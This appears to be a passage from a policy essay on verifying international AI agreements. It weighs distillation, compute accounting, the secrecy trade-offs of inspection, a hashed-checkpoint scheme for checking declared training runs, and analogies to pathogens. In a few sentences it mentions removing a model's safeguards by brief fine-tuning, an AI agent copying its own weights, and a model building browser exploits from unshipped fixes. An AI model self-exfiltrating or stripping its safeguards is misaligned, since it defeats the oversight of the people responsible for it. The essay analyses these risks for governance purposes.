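American officials warned Chinese regulators in July 2026 that some distillation might amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called it a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Outsiders don't have the evidence to settle this, but the arithmetic suggests that distillation lets developers do more with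 their chips but doesn't remove the need for them. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

Distillation also has a weakness as a way around controls, because it depends on access to the teacher model, which the model's owner can refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors, and they can close accounts that collect answers in bulk. Outsiders cannot distill a model that a company keeps to itself. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs. But these limits on access are controls on customers, and an inspectorate that only counted chips would contribute nothing to them.

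### What a count of chips leaves out

Plutonium keeps traces of its history, such as the americium that exposed North Korea's false declaration in 1992, but a chip that has trained a dangerous model looks exactly like one used all year to recommend films. Training doesn't use chips up or turn them into anything else, so an inspector who checks the number of chips against the records will find none missing in either case.

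Inspectors could try to balance operations instead of chips. Suppose a data center has 100,000 H100s working at 40% of top speed all year. They perform

$$10^5 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (3.15 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}$$

If inspectors can match this total to declared work with a standard error of 5%, that error is about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. By the test applied earlier to the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, they would have a 95% chance of noticing a hidden run only if it used at least $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, twice the threshold in many American proposals. Even 5% may be optimistic, since chips often wait for data or sit idle for innocent reasons.

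Nuclear inspectors can measure radiation when a count doesn't answer their question. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable measurement for detecting a harmful system before it does harm. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

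Hatz cites a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, which examined the successes and failures of nuclear verification. Baker concluded that the difficulties with AI might be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, if rules focus on chips and governments prepare the methods and institutions in advance. That is plausible for finding large training runs, but less so for judging what a model is for, because inspectors would have to examine the data, the code or the model itself.

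### Inspection and secrets

Those are the things companies and armed forces most want to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this kind of problem has blocked most arms control. A deal needs enough transparency for one side to see that the other is complying. But inspectors looking for banned weapons on a base may also learn how to attack it. If they would learn too much, the inspected state is safer without the deal.

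Their model shows why weak monitoring isn't enough. Suppose a state that arms in secret has a chance $\lambda$ of succeeding in each period, and outsiders have a chance $\tau$ of detecting an attempt that has not succeeded yet. Leaving out a discount for the future, a deal that relies only on spies and satellites can hold if

$$\big[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)\big]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

Here $S$ is the value of avoiding an arms race or a war, $G$ is how much better off the state would be if it armed successfully than if the deal collapsed, and $k$ is the cost of trying. With $\lambda$ at 5%, the bracket is 0.24 if outsiders detect 20% of attempts and 0.81 if they detect 80%, so the fear of losing the deal counts for more than three times as much at the higher detection rate. Admitting inspectors is the obvious way to raise $\tau$, but it may also improve the other side's prospects in a war.

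Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. After 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even when it had nothing left to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits on arms without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Iran now fears that inspectors' findings could guide the next air strikes, which fits the same pattern.

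Daley applies the argument to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute. Companies would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without limiting either.

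Daley expects that even under this modest bargain, solving one verification problem may make another worse. Better AI tools would help the secretariat spot an undeclared run but also infer trade and military secrets from the same records. A government that responded by disclosing less would leave more doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the deal in the other country could use that doubt to demand more access. A country that thinks its lead in AI will give it a lasting advantage also has little reason to give warning at all.

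Engineers hope to ease the trade-off with checks that give inspectors an answer but not the underlying data. For example, a developer could save the weights at regular intervals during training and hand over a hash of each snapshot, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would later choose some intervals at random. A sealed computer that both sides had examined would repeat the training for each chosen interval and report only whether it arrived at the next snapshot. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 60 of them would give a

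$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

chance of finding at least one. If the run had 1,000 intervals, this would take 6% of the original compute.

The scheme has practical difficulties. Chips can round numbers differently when they repeat the same work, so the computer has to tolerate small discrepancies without letting a cheater exploit them. Both governments also have to trust a machine that one of them could have tampered with. And like nuclear accounting, the check can show that a developer described its declared runs correctly, but not that it declared every run, so inspectors would still need to know what all the other chips were doing. Secure counters on the chips could help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would not be in wide use before 2032.

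Until such tools are ready, governments have to choose between intrusive inspection and a good deal of doubt, and they have sometimes chosen inspection. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead adversaries that had expected deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

### No enrichment level for computing

Even if inspectors can see what a chip is computing, they still have to decide whether the computation is dangerous. Uranium enriched to 4% is reactor fuel and uranium enriched to 90% is weapons material, whatever its owner says. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that no such property separates peaceful from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent.

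Japan built its Rokkasho plant to recover plutonium for civilian fuel, so describing reprocessing as a step with no peaceful purpose makes nuclear safeguards sound simpler than they are. Still, inspectors can learn something about purpose from a sample of uranium, and they have nothing equivalent to sample in a data center.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the policy researcher Lauren Kahn make a broader case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), starting with how widely people use AI. They argue that AI is useful almost everywhere and is not itself a weapon, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the most important use of fission in world politics is the bomb. AI might help a country build weapons of mass destruction, but so would more physics PhDs, and governments don't regulate degrees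 as they do weapons.

Horowitz and Kahn next object that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but Horowitz and Kahn expect smuggling, Chinese chipmaking and more efficient algorithms to weaken any control on them. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. In AI, they think such controls only delay competitors. If free models are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, countries will also have less reason to stockpile restricted chips.

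This part of the case relies too much on the scarcity of nuclear materials. States can mine uranium and build centrifuges without the cartel's help, and leading AI chips are currently harder to make than centrifuges. The IAEA also inspects material that a state produced from its own ore, which no exporter controlled. But Horowitz and Kahn are probably right that the advantage in chips is temporary, and a treaty meant to last for decades could not depend on it.

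They also argue that AI's strategic value rises by degrees. A country with one crude nuclear bomb is in a very different position from one with none, whereas the benefit of AI, like that of machine guns or electricity, depends on how good the technology is and how well people use it. They allow that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. If they are right, AI has no natural counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantity. That makes a limit harder to choose but not impossible, since the superpowers agreed on missile numbers in 1972 even though the value of additional missiles also rises by degrees.

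Supporters of compute limits answer that scale can serve as a rough dividing line, because few ordinary users need thousands of AI chips. But large cloud companies do, and running a popular chatbot can take as many chips as a major training run, often in the same building. Growth in computing capacity is also bringing more users near the line. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly additions would be almost 16 times larger after three years.

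Scale works better if it is used only to decide whom to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses tonnage this way. A large phosgene plant has to accept inspection even though it has done nothing wrong. A company with 10,000 chips could likewise have to explain what it uses them for, without any presumption of danger. The people who examine the model would still have the hard task of judging its purpose, and the rule would miss small users with dangerous models.

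Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the U.S. Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for products that many people use. They worry that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from this. Klyman and Piliero would limit what states do with AI. They point to the 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and to a Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. That agreement restricted dangerous maneuvers instead of ships, so it did not go out of date as navies changed. Such rules avoid the need to define dangerous computing. But product standards work best on companies that want to sell openly, and a promise about conduct gives other countries little to check until someone breaks it.

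### Weights and pathogens

In most of these respects, a released model resembles anthrax bacteria more than plutonium. Anyone who has a copy of the model or a sample of the bacteria can make more, so inspectors can't use a count of what exists now to predict how much there will be next week. A thief can take a copy and leave the original in place. Neither has a threshold amount below which a theft is harmless, and the same copy or sample can be used for a defensive project or an attack.

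AI models and biological agents also come in many variants. Klyman and Piliero note that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it briefly on dangerous data. The altered file has a different hash, so a list of forbidden files would miss it, much as some DNA screening tools missed harmful proteins that researchers had redesigned. Restricting access to the original also gives only partial protection. Scientists rebuilt horsepox without a sample of the virus, and a developer can approximate a closed model through distillation or by training a similar one later with less compute.

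The resemblance is weaker before release. Anthrax lives in soil all over the world, but leading models come from a few companies that train them in large, visible data centers. At that stage a closed model is more like smallpox, which officially exists in only two laboratories, and making such a model is easier to notice than growing any germ. Weights also do nothing until someone supplies the chips and electricity to run them, whereas a contagious virus spreads without further help from the person who released it. Even an AI agent that copied its own weights would need chips to run on. Companies that rent out chips could therefore check their customers as DNA suppliers do, although a model that runs on a desktop machine escapes that check, just as a benchtop synthesizer can escape the screening of DNA orders.

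Klyman and Piliero borrow another practice from biology. They suggest that companies assess the risks of advanced models in secure facilities before deploying them, under standards like those for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The assessment has to come before release because afterward only defenses can reduce the harm. Defenses against cyberattacks can be quick, since a software company can send a fix to millions of users within days, while a new vaccine usually takes far longer. But even days can be too slow, as when GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.
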